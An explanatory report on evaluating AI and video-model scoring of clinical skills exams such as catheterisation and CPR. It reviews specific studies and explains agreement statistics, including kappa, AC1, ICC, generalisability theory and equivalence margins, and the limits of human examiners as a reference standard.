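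The result was the opposite for resuscitation. In the Virginia recordings, a system using only sound identified the current step 38% of the time, compared with 61% for one using video and the smartwatch. Weerasinghe and colleagues think sound alone did worse because responders didn't consistently say what they were doing.

A school could ask trainees to narrate their actions, but this would change the test. In Virginia, members of the public struggled to narrate while doing CPR, and the researchers told them to concentrate on the task. Marks would also depend more on knowing which phrases earn credit and on clear sound, which the recordings of two students in Nanjing lacked.

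### Learning mistakes from edited videos

Software needs examples of mistakes to recognise them, and collections of labelled nursing videos are scarce. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Procedural Analysis via Video-Language Models for AI-assisted Nursing Skills Assessment*, made their own examples at Purdue University. They started with a small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and NurViD, a public collection of about 1,500 videos covering 51 nursing procedures. They used GPT-4o to write timed descriptions of the steps from frames taken once a second. They blanked out one segment of a clip to imitate a missing step, and swapped two segments or moved the first to the end to imitate steps in the wrong order. They trained the model on more than 10,000 clips for missing steps and nearly 4,000 for steps in the wrong order.

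The best version of the model had an F1 score of 0.620 at detecting missing steps, up from 0.399 before training. F1 combines recall, the share of missing steps that the model detects, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall rose from 0.331 to 0.873, while precision fell slightly from 0.503 to 0.480. The trained model therefore raised far more alarms, and slightly more than half of them were false. If about half of the test clips had a missing step, a program that flagged every clip would have an F1 of 0.67, so much of the gain may come from flagging more clips. The model placed the missing step within one second of the correct moment only 23% of the time.

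The edited mistakes also differ from real ones. A trainee who forgets to wash her hands goes straight to the gloves, and the software has to detect the missing step. A model trained on blanked clips might instead learn to detect the blank, which a real recording wouldn't contain. Reordered clips have a similar flaw, because objects can jump about at each cut. Neither kind of edit imitates a step done badly, such as cleaning with a contaminated glove. Chang and colleagues suggest that such systems may at first have to supplement other assessment, citing the model's imprecise timing, but the artificial mistakes are at least as good a reason.

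### Rewriting a paper checklist for a machine

A paper form leaves much to the examiner's judgment. "Maintains sterile technique" is enough for an experienced nurse, who knows what counts as a breach and how to handle a doubtful one, but a general model needs more of this written down. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform of that name converts such forms for a model to use. UT Southwestern has graded more than 7,000 student encounters with the platform since autumn 2023.

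The school puts each item in one row of a spreadsheet. The row contains the question, a description of the performance that earns each score, the evidence to use (video, audio or a written note) and any extra instructions. The software checks the spreadsheet, groups items that use the same kind of evidence and combines 8 to 20 of them into one prompt. A prompt can include a time hint, so that only one phase of the encounter counts towards an item.

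Scoring then takes two steps. The model first writes a free-form account of what it found, and the platform then sorts that account into evidence, a reason and a score for each item. Shakur and colleagues find that free-form writing produces more detailed reasoning than a fixed format. If the sorting fails, the software can repeat this step without analysing the video again, which is much fairer than scoring the item as a "no".

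Here is how a school might rewrite three items from the catheter station in this style. The wording is invented.

| Paper item | Evidence | Wording for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gains consent | Audio | 0: does not ask. 1: asks without explaining the procedure. 2: explains it in plain words, and the patient agrees before the trainee begins. |
| Maintains sterile technique | Video | 0: a sterile glove or the catheter touches a non-sterile surface and the trainee carries on. 1: this happens, and the trainee replaces the item. 2: no such contact. Extra instruction: if the hands leave the picture, report this and do not assume that technique was sterile. |
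| Inflates the balloon safely | Video | 0: injects saline before urine appears. 1: waits for urine but does not advance the catheter further. 2: waits for urine, advances the catheter, then injects. |

Rewriting the marking criteria for the software brings out decisions that examiners may have been making privately. Two lecturers might disagree about whether a trainee who contaminates a glove, notices and changes it should lose a mark. Settling the question in advance would help the lecturers as much as the software. More specific wording can also leave something out, because sterile technique includes habits that a list of what the trainee touches can't fully describe.

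Shakur and colleagues warn that a vague item such as "communicates effectively" produces unstable scores however good the model is, and that changes in wording can shift scores even when the meaning stays the same. They also treat a few extracted frames and continuous video as different test conditions, even with the same model. They note that a company can alter a hosted model without changing its name. A school should therefore record the wording, model and frame rate with every score, and recheck the scores when any of them changes.

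Scores on OASIS are provisional until a human evaluator accepts or overrides them. In one recent set of examinations, the AI's agreement with human graders was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while human graders' agreement with each other was 0.73. Shakur and colleagues present their figures as observations from routine use, not as controlled measurements. They also estimate that the platform cuts manual grading by 95% to 97%, partly because evaluators can accept many scores at once. A school that relies on human review should find out how many of those scores evaluators check against the recording.

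## Measuring agreement between the machine and examiners

Measured by kappa, OASIS agreed with human graders more closely than the graders agreed with each other. But kappa depends on the proportion of trainees who did well as well as on how often the scorers agreed, so the comparison is reliable only if both figures come from similar sets of performances. The other common agreement statistics also have limitations, which a school needs to know before it can judge a published figure.

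### Pass or fail on one item

Percentage agreement is the number of performances that get the same mark from both scorers, divided by the total. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. If two scorers each pass 95 of 100 trainees at random, they will still agree on about 90.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for agreement that occurs by chance. The formula is (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. p_e is the product of the two scorers' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

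Suppose a machine and an examiner each score 100 performances of one step.

| | Examiner passes | Examiner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 90 | 5 |
| Machine fails | 5 | 0 |

If the machine and an examiner each pass 95 of 100 students and agree on 90, the observed agreement (p_a) is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

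Many statisticians find this result absurd and call it the kappa paradox. Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* describes as a "paradox-resistant alternative". AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different chance term. For two categories, that term is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average of the two pass rates. Here it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

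Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, encountered the paradox when three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether each had randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. The reported agreement was 0.842, which matches all three agreeing on 48 of the 57 trials, yet kappa was only 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881. Zec and colleagues suggest that researchers might always use AC1. They found that the paradox becomes evident once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases, which must be true of most steps on a clinical checklist.

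However, AC1 can hide what matters most to a school. The next table compares the machine above with three other invented machines, taking the examiner's marks as correct.

| Machine | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0 of 5 |
| Passes everybody | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0 of 5 |
| Catches most failures, with 9 false alarms | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 4 of 5 |
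| Same agreement, but half the trainees fail | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 45 of 50 |

AC1 is highest for a machine that passes everyone, and only slightly lower for one that catches four in five failures. Kappa does separate these two machines, but it also doubles between the third and fourth rows, although overall agreement is the same and the share of failures caught rises only from 80% to 90%.

A programme with the results in the first row should conclude that the two scorers agree about adequate performances, but it has no evidence yet that they agree about inadequate ones. Sensitivity (the share of adequate performances that the machine rates adequate) is 90 of 95, and specificity (the share of inadequate performances that it rates inadequate) is 0 of 5. Five inadequate performances are too few to show that the machine cannot detect them, since a machine that detects nearly half could still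 miss five in a row by chance. The programme should review the ten disputed recordings, collect many more inadequate performances, and publish the four counts beside any coefficient. In the meantime, it should not let the machine pass anyone on that step.

Verbal labels make agreement coefficients even harder to interpret. Landis and Koch's widely used scale calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one set of psychiatric ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so on this scale its agreement was moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement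 in radiological studies*, consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. They also warn that researchers can't reliably compare kappa values across studies.

### Marks on a scale

When an item carries 0 to 4 marks, a gap of one mark matters less than a gap of four. Weighted kappa therefore penalises larger disagreements more heavily. The usual version, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), squares each gap, so a difference of four marks counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. QWK equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two scorers to the average squared gap expected if their marks were unrelated.

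Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can be fairly high even when the scorers never give the same mark. If an examiner gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 marks to equal numbers of trainees and the machine always gives one mark fewer, percentage agreement is zero but QWK is 0.71. The average squared gap between their marks is 1, and the gap expected by chance is 3.5, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.5.

The Pearson correlation for the same marks is a perfect 1. Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations (SDs). It measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, whichever line that is, so it doesn't detect whether a machine is always harsh or squeezes every trainee into a narrow band. These errors may not matter if a school only wants to rank trainees, but they matter a great deal when the pass mark is fixed.

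### The forms of the ICC

For total scores, most researchers report an intraclass correlation coefficient. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between trainees:

- Consistency ICC = trainee variance / (trainee variance + error variance)
- Absolute-agreement ICC = trainee variance / (trainee variance + scorer variance + error variance)

Scorer variance reflects how far the scorers' averages differ. If trainees' scores have an SD of 8 and the machine marks everyone exactly 10 points lower than the examiner, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is about 0.56. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, and also the older one-way ICC, which doesn't separate scorer differences from other error. If the consistency ICC is higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, one scorer is systematically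 harsher.

Geijer and colleagues list four choices that determine the result: whether the same scorers rated everyone, whether those scorers represent a wider group, whether the figure describes one scorer or an average of several, and whether consistency or absolute agreement matters. Reporting the figure for an average can make agreement look stronger. If single scorers have an ICC of 0.60, the average of two has an ICC of 0.75, but only the 0.60 applies to a school that will use one score.

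The label on an intraclass correlation coefficient doesn't reliably show whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o in Video-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, use "ICC(2,1)" for a consistency coefficient, while Jiang and colleagues at Ruijin Hospital use it for absolute agreement.

An ICC also depends on how much the test-takers vary in skill. If each scorer's error has an SD of 3 points, the ICC is 0.88 in a class whose true scores have an SD of 8, but 0.50 in a class whose true scores have an SD of 3, even though the scoring is equally accurate in both. A study that mixes beginners with experts can therefore report a high ICC for software that would be little use for telling final-year students apart.

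### Limits of agreement and the pass mark

Limits of agreement show how many marks apart the machine's and examiner's scores are likely to be. To calculate them, an evaluator subtracts the examiner's score from the machine's for each trainee, then takes the average difference plus and minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie in that range. Because the limits are in marks, teachers can judge them without relying on labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement.

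The limits of agreement cannot show whether a gap of, say, nine points is tolerable, or which scorer was right. They can also mislead if the machine is accurate for strong trainees and erratic for weak ones, because one range then covers both groups.

Trainees care whether being scored by a machine or an examiner changes their result. Evaluators can measure this by counting the trainees who pass with one scorer and fail with the other. They should count machine-only passes and examiner-only passes separately, because passing an unsafe trainee and failing a safe one do different harm. The count depends heavily on where the pass mark falls relative to trainees' scores, since a nine-point error does not change the result of a trainee 20 points above the mark.

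### The Ruijin Hospital study

Jiang and colleagues built a system to assess basic life support, which involves checking a collapsed patient, calling for help, giving CPR and using a defibrillator. RTMPose, a posture model, locates the candidate's joints. ST-GCN classifies the movements, and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, corrects the video results. YOLOX recognises equipment and Whisper transcribes speech. A distance sensor under the manikin's chest wall measures compression depth and recoil, so the system does not have to estimate depth from video. The developers trained the system on 342 recordings of key actions, then on 158 recordings of complete assessments.

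In August 2024, 95 newly recruited nurses took the test. Each nurse started the test by speaking into a microphone. Two minutes after the first compression, the system announced that the defibrillator had arrived. One of four experienced examiners watched through one-way glass and used the same form, which has 50 items, each scored 0 or 2.

The system failed during ten of the tests because of network delays, freezing or failed uploads. Six of the ten nurses affected retook the test after engineers intervened, and the other four never completed it with the system. Jiang and colleagues excluded all ten, partly because the interruption might have upset the nurses. The agreement figures therefore cover only nurses whose tests ran without a system failure. Jiang and colleagues call the 10.5% failure rate unacceptable for high-stakes certification.

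The machine gave the other 85 nurses an average score of 81.95 (SD 9.13), and the examiners gave them 82.35 (SD 8.65). The difference was not significant in a t-test (t = −0.294, p = 0.769), and the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.868 (95% CI 0.803 to 0.912). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the machine's marking is consistent with the examiners' and that its scores can serve as the candidates' scores.

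The t-test is weak support for that conclusion. It tests whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and the result can be non-significant simply because the study is small or the scores are noisy. With ten trainees and differences that have an SD of 9 points, even an average gap of 5 points would not be significant.

Jiang and colleagues describe the test as paired, meaning that it uses the difference between each nurse's two scores, but their result matches an unpaired test, which treats the scores as coming from two separate groups of 85 people. The standard error of an unpaired test would be √((9.13² + 8.65²) / 85) = 1.364, and −0.40 / 1.364 gives −0.293, the reported figure apart from rounding. A paired test could give that result only if the two sets of scores were almost unrelated, which the ICC contradicts.

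An unpaired test uses only the averages and SDs, so its result doesn't depend on which score belongs to which nurse. Randomly reassigning the software's 85 scores among the nurses would still have given a t of about −0.29.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the standard deviation (SD) of the paired differences, but they give two different answers. Alongside the ICC, Jiang and colleagues report an F value (the ratio of variation between nurses to leftover error) of 14.113. For two scorers, the variance of the differences is twice the sum of the two score variances, divided by F + 1. That is 2 × (9.13² + 8.65²) / 15.113 = 20.9, which gives an SD of about 4.6. But their power analysis, which calculates how small an effect the study could detect, uses an SD of 9.89.

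| | If the SD is 4.6 (from the ICC) | If the SD is 9.89 (from the power analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between machine and examiner | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Paired t | −0.81 | −0.37 |
| Limits of agreement, machine minus examiner | −9.4 to +8.6 | −19.8 to +19.0 |
| Nurses whose result would change at a pass mark of 80 | About 16 in 100 | About 36 in 100 |

The last row assumes normally distributed scores and a hypothetical pass mark. With a pass mark of 60, hardly any results would change in either case, because few nurses scored that low.

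The smaller SD seems likelier because it fits the ICC, the ICC's F value and the SDs of the two sets of scores. The 9.89 may be an error. But nine points is more than four checklist items, and 19 points is more than nine items, so a school should ask for the paired scores before relying on either figure. The article also gives the examiners' average fatigue rating before the session as 73.50 in the abstract but 63.00 in the results.

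Even the better version of the figures has weaknesses. Each nurse had only one examiner, so we don't know how closely two Ruijin examiners would have agreed. The ICC formula assumes that the same scorers rated everyone, but four examiners shared the scoring. Jiang and colleagues also cite the nearly identical Cronbach's alphas of the two sets of scores (0.693 and 0.688) as evidence that the software replicated the structure of human assessment. But alpha measures how closely the items on a form are related to one another, and two scorers could have identical alphas while marking different items as missed.

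### Testing for equivalence

To claim that two scoring methods are equivalent, a school has to set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference it would tolerate. An ordinary t-test assumes no difference and looks for evidence of one, whereas an equivalence test assumes a difference at least as large as the margin, in either direction, and looks for evidence against it. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval and fails, but it would pass if a non-significant t-test counted as evidence of equivalence.

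If the Ruijin team had set an equivalence margin of 3 points, the average scores would have been equivalent with either SD, since the 90% interval for the average difference runs from −1.2 to +0.4 with the smaller SD and from −2.2 to +1.4 with the larger one. The data therefore support the claim that, across a group of nurses like these, the machine's average score differs from the examiners' by less than 3 points, which is narrower than the study's conclusion.

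Each nurse receives their own score, so individual scores need a margin as well as the average. A school might decide that the limits of agreement must lie within 6 points, the value of three checklist items. The Ruijin system would fail that test with either SD. The limits are estimates, and with 85 nurses and the smaller SD each is uncertain by about 1.7 points, so a careful school would require them to stay inside the margin even after allowing for that uncertainty.

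Six points is only an illustration. A sensible margin depends on how many trainees usually score near the pass mark and how far apart two trained examiners' scores tend to be. The school should write the margin down before seeing any results, because almost any tool counts as equivalent to an examiner if the margin is wide enough.

### Thresholds borrowed from essay scoring

Clinical educators have no settled rule for how much agreement is enough, but people who score essays by computer have used one for years. It comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, set out its three thresholds:

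- QWK or the correlation between machine and human should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The difference between the average scores should be less than 0.15 SDs.

The usual argument for a cut-off of 0.70 is that its square is about a half, so the machine accounts for roughly half the variation in human scores. The cut-off is more a convention than a finding about harm, and Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of cut-offs for kappa "rather arbitrary".

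The thresholds work best together. The machine that always gave one mark fewer had a QWK of 0.71, but the averages were 0.89 SDs apart, so it would fail the third threshold. It also matters how closely human raters agree with each other. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of GPT-4 and an older essay-scoring program on a writing test for trainee teachers. The averaged scores correlated at 0.75 with a human rater, which clears 0.70, but two human raters correlated at 0.94.

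Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies of language models scoring short written answers and found that some of the tasks easiest for human scorers were the hardest for the models. A school therefore can't assume that software will do well on the items examiners find easy, and needs to compare machine and examiner scores item by item.

The Ruijin results meet the threshold for the difference between the averages, which is about 0.05 SDs. The correlation is well above its threshold if it is 0.87 and well below it if it is 0.38. Without a second examiner, nobody can check how far agreement between the machine and the examiner falls below agreement between two examiners.

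Passing all three thresholds may still not be enough. Casabianca and colleagues describe an item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost identical human and machine averages. Even so, the machine's error in predicting the human "true score" was only 25% lower than if everyone had been given the average mark. The true score is the average a response would get from a very large number of raters. Calculating this reduction in error requires two human ratings for at least some responses, which is another reason for a school to pay for a second examiner on a sample.

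Testing bodies also use human checks alongside the thresholds. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the state used these thresholds when software scored about 9.7 million answers on its reading and writing tests. Human scorers also marked about 28% of the answers, including a random tenth and those the software scored with low confidence, and their marks became final. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests, so a school can't cite them to support dropping the examiner.

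The thresholds are a poor fit for a safety-critical step. Suppose examiners find a contaminated glove in 100 of 1,000 catheterisations, and the software flags 60 of those with no false alarms. Agreement is 96%, and kappa (the same as QWK when there are only two marks) is 0.73. The average marks differ by just under 0.15 SDs. If kappa between two examiners is 0.80, the software's kappa is only 0.07 lower. The software therefore meets every threshold even though it misses 40 of the 100 contaminated gloves.

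Contaminated gloves can infect a patient, so the school should set a maximum rate at which the software may miss them and collect enough real or staged errors to test it. If the software catches all of 60 contaminated gloves, the school can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of errors like those. If it catches all of 20, the miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

### Why a machine's agreement with itself proves little

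Developers often report that their software gives the same score when it marks a recording twice. The Nanjing system did so even though its marks were faulty. This can happen because a machine's score has three parts: the mark the performance deserves, a fixed error that recurs whenever the software marks that recording, and random variation between runs. Running the software again changes only the random part. If the fixed errors have an SD of 9 points and there is no random variation, the ICC between runs is 1.0, yet scores can be about 18 points too high or too low.

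Averaging the scores from repeated runs reduces random variation but does not correct fixed errors, so a school that averages ten runs may become more confident in a wrong mark.

Poor repeatability, however, can rule software out. If two runs correlate at only 0.64, a single run can't be expected to correlate with the deserved mark, or anything else, at more than the square root of that, 0.80. A trainee near the pass mark might also pass on one run and fail on the next. Testing repeatability takes little effort and is worth doing first.

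General models do not always give the same response the same score, even on their most predictable setting. When Casabianca and colleagues (2025) set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, a Llama model they had adapted for the task repeated its scores exactly, but GPT-4 did not. They recommend rescoring a fixed set of responses during each scoring period, as testing companies already do with human raters, so that any change in the scores must come from the scorer. For a clinical school, that set should include recordings with agreed expert marks, so that the check tests accuracy as well as consistency.

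## Choosing what to compare the machine with

An ICC of 0.87 between software and an examiner shows how closely the software's scores match that examiner's. How much this should reassure a school depends on how well the examiner marks. Researchers compare the machine's score with a reference standard, which is often the mark of one examiner who watched the performance once.

### How much examiners differ

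Large schools run several circuits of an OSCE in parallel, and each student meets only one group of examiners. If one group awards higher marks, the school can't tell whether those examiners saw better students or were more lenient. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, a study at Keele University in England, where 113 third-year medical students took a 12-station examination in front of eight groups of examiners. The researchers filmed six students and asked examiners from every group to score four recordings of the station they had examined, so that all the groups marked some of the same performances.

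A student of average ability would have scored 75.9% with the most lenient group of examiners and 68.8% with the strictest, a gap 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability. Adjusting for these differences changed whether up to 18 of the 113 students passed, depending on where the school set the pass mark. Software that copied the most lenient group perfectly would have appeared about seven percentage points too generous when compared with the strictest.

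Examiners' marking also changes during the day, an effect known as drift. Some of the Keele examiners scored the recordings between live students, and some saw a given recording early while others saw it late. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, found that the recordings averaged 19.9 points out of 27 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The marking must have changed, because the performances were identical. Drift is hard to predict. The same researchers found no such trend across all the marks from the examination, and they cite one study in which examiners became more lenient as the day went on and another in which they became stricter. In the second study, students seen last scored 3.27% lower than those seen first, and according to the review *The sights and insights of examiners in objective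 structured clinical examinations*, two failing students would probably have passed in the morning.

*OSCE rater cognition*, an interview study in several centres, found that newer examiners kept rigidly to the marking instructions, while experienced ones were comfortable bending them. So when software that applies the marking form literally disagrees with a senior examiner, the examiner may have departed from the form on purpose.

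Some of these departures may be reasonable. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, distinguish between treating differences among assessors as error and treating them as legitimate differences of opinion between experts. Two good nurses might disagree about a trainee who stops halfway through a procedure to reassure an anxious patient, though they should not disagree about whether she washed her hands. If the software's score matches one nurse's judgment of the pause, it reflects that nurse's opinion, and the school should decide whether it agrees.

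Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found that training had inconsistent effects on marking. In the largest trial, with 171 assessors from 12 medical schools, one group watched and discussed two benchmark performances before scoring two others. Their marks were no more accurate overall than the control group's, but they marked the borderline performance more accurately, and the most extreme examiners moved closer to the rest. This is useful near a pass mark, but a single trained examiner's marks still can't be treated as the correct ones.

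### Separating the sources of variation

Generalisability theory is a method for finding out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. It treats a mark as the overall average plus the effects of the trainee, the station and the examiner, the effects of particular combinations of these, and whatever is left over. A trainee-by-station effect, for example, means that a student does unusually well or badly at one station. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the reliability of a ranking when the same examiners score every station:

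Reliability = T / (T + TS/s + TE/e + R/(s × e))

T is the variance between trainees, TS is the trainee-by-station variance, TE is the trainee-by-examiner variance, and R is the remaining variance. The number of stations is s, and the number of examiners is e.

When the pass mark is fixed, an examiner's general harshness can affect who passes, so pass or fail decisions call for a stricter coefficient, called Phi. Phi also counts as error the variance between examiners, between stations, and from examiners being harsher at some stations than at others. *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment* reports only Phi because its examination judged students against a fixed standard.

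Suppose a school estimates these variances for a single mark: trainees 30, stations 20, examiners 10, trainee-by-station 60, trainee-by-examiner 5, station-by-examiner 5 and remainder 30. If one scorer marks all eight stations in an exam, the reliability of the ranking is 30 / (30 + 60/8 + 5 + 30/8), or 0.65. If each station has its own examiner, the trainee-by-examiner variance is also divided by eight, and the reliability rises to 0.72.

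| Design | Reliability for ranking | Phi, for pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 stations, one scorer for all of them | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8 stations, a different examiner at each | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 8 stations, two different examiners at each | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 16 stations, a different examiner at each | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The last two designs need the same number of examiners, but the one with more stations is more reliable because trainee-by-station variance is the largest component. The top row quantifies the risk of having one program score every station, assuming its habits vary as much as an examiner's. The school could move the pass mark to correct for a program that is harsh on everyone, but that wouldn't correct for one that marks down a particular trainee's way of working.

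Real examinations show a similar pattern. In *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training*, Pfeil, Iasevoli and Recker (2026) tested students at two stations, each on a different randomly chosen organ. Examiners accounted for 7% of the variance in scores and the organ for 22%. Pairs of examiners agreed well, with ICCs of 0.78 and 0.73, but students' scores at the two stations correlated at only 0.17. The researchers estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.70 would take about five stations with standardised organs.

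The examiners' share is sometimes much larger. *eOSCE stations live versus remote evaluation and scores variability* (Bouzid, Mullaert and colleagues, 2022) attributed 23%, 17% and 33% of the variance at three online stations in Paris to the raters. A school therefore needs to estimate its own figure. This requires several examiners to score some of the same performances, as *Assessing the Reliability of Performance Assessment Scores* explains.

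Raters can be consistent and still produce less reliable scores. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters varied less than human raters, but with two tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.71 for AI and 0.81 for humans. The AI raters may have agreed with one another but separated strong writers from weak ones less clearly than the human raters did.

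### Examiners who agree and are still wrong

Agreement statistics can't reveal a mistake that examiners share. Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, could look for such mistakes because their students worked in virtual reality, which logged every action they took. At Oxford, 91 final-year medical students treated a sick child in a 12-minute simulated emergency, choosing their actions from menus. The log did not show whether a student had spoken to the child, the carer or the nurse, so the researchers added this by hand from the video.

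Four clinical examiners each marked the same 30 students. They described aloud what they thought the student was doing, then explained their grades while filling in a form covering eight areas, such as prescribing, and an overall outcome. They agreed well, scoring about 0.65 to 0.86 on AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales. But 73 of the 120 transcripts of what they said (60.8%) contained at least one factual error.

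Examiners made 104 errors in all. In half, the examiner described an action that the student never took. In the other half, the examiner attributed a real action to the wrong person, for example by crediting the child with something the carer had said. One examiner remarked, "They requested a lumbar puncture", and later marked the student down for it, although the student had not requested one. Software that correctly recorded no such request would have been counted as wrong in a comparison with that examiner.

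Rogers and colleagues judged that 53 of the errors affected a grade, usually by raising it. These errors also affected the pass mark, which was set by borderline regression. This method fits a line through students' scores and their overall grades, then sets the pass mark at the score corresponding to a borderline grade. Undeserved marks for some students therefore raised the pass mark for everyone. Correcting all 53 errors changed the scores of 23 of the 30 students, lowered the pass mark from 46.3% to 45.2%, and moved one student from fail to pass. Examiners had also wrongly marked down two of that student's actions.

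These results come from one scenario, and one researcher identified all the errors. The corrections assume that each error was worth exactly one step on a three-step scale. The 60.8% is therefore not an estimate for OSCEs in general. Even so, whether a student requested a lumbar puncture is a matter of fact. Different examiners sometimes made the same error about the same student, so a majority vote would not always have removed it.

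The researchers then built a checker that audits examiners rather than scoring students. One model matches each logged action to a moment in the video and identifies whom the student was addressing. A language model then lists the actions the examiner claims to have seen and looks for each one in the record. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, precision was 69.9% and recall was 76.7%, so about three in ten flags were wrong and the checker missed nearly a quarter of the errors.

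Rogers and colleagues also report that the checker would raise the share of factually correct transcripts from 39.2% to 79.2%. The higher figure counts a transcript as corrected if the checker found every error in it, even if it also raised false alarms, so somebody still has to review each flag. They warn that examiners may accept the flags that suit them and dismiss the others. They want schools to use the results to improve examining generally, not to manage individual examiners without their consent.

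A log records that an action took place but not how well the student did it. Rogers and colleagues regard hesitation, confidence and timing as part of clinical performance, so they want to keep human examiners. Their method would also be hard to apply to a catheter station, because a plastic manikin doesn't record what the student did.

### Instructors and GPT-4o against a manikin

Chest compressions allow a more direct check, because sensors in a manikin can measure them. Park and colleagues at Hallym University's hospital in Dongtan, South Korea, filmed 130 members of the public taking a resuscitation test after training. They used 20 recordings to develop instructions for GPT-4o and the other 110 for the comparison. Seven certified instructors scored 12 items as adequate or inadequate, first live and then from video two weeks later. GPT-4o scored the same items from the video.

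The sensors provided the reference standard for four of the items. In the table, sensitivity again refers to adequate performances and specificity to inadequate ones. The counts in the second column were calculated from the published percentages.

| Item | Inadequate performances, out of 110 | Live instructors: sensitivity, specificity | GPT-4o: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | 27 | 84.3%, 25.9% | 94.0%, 11.1% |
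| Compression rate | 64 | 82.6%, 29.7% | 78.3%, 4.7% |
| Compression depth | 46 | 81.2%, 47.8% | 40.6%, 76.1% |
| Full chest recoil | 65 | 77.8%, 24.6% | 35.6%, 69.2% |

The instructors were lenient on every item. They passed 49 of the 65 learners who did not let the chest rise fully between compressions. *Validating peer-led assessments of CPR performance* also found that instructors consistently overestimated compression quality, and it cites earlier work in which instructors accepted inadequate depth 55% of the time and incorrect hand position 49% of the time. Software that matched such instructors would pass many people whose compressions were too shallow.

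The results for hand position show how misleading agreement with instructors can be. GPT-4o and the live instructors gave the same mark to 89% of learners, and the AC1 was 0.86, which is almost perfect on the usual verbal scale. But GPT-4o passed 102 of the 110 learners and identified only 3 of the 27 whose hand position was wrong according to the sensors, while the instructors identified 7. A program that passed everyone would have matched the sensors for 83 learners, compared with 81 for GPT-4o and 77 for the instructors.

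Neither GPT-4o nor the instructors could tell good recoil from bad much better than chance. A scorer who passed people at random would have a sensitivity and specificity adding up to about 100%, and the instructors' figures add up to 102% and GPT-4o's to 105%. The main difference was that the instructors passed 84 learners and GPT-4o passed 36. Park and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o as a second reader to check lenient instructors because it was strict on depth and recoil, but they had told it to mark strictly and conservatively, which may explain some of its strictness. Its results on compression rate were worse than chance, probably because the system processed only one or two frames a second. Newer models can examine more frames, so GPT-4o's results may soon be out of date, but the evidence about instructors doesn't depend on the model.

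Park and colleagues ran 11 of the 110 videos through GPT-4o again, two because the system had failed to process them and nine because it had clearly misapplied the form, for example by scoring an item that the video didn't show. They report this openly, but the reruns probably make GPT-4o look better than it would in routine use, where somebody would have to notice each failure. The instructors had no comparable chance to withdraw a mark. A fairer analysis would also report the results using the original marks for those nine videos. GPT-4o scored each of the other videos only once, so the study can't show how much its marks would vary between runs.

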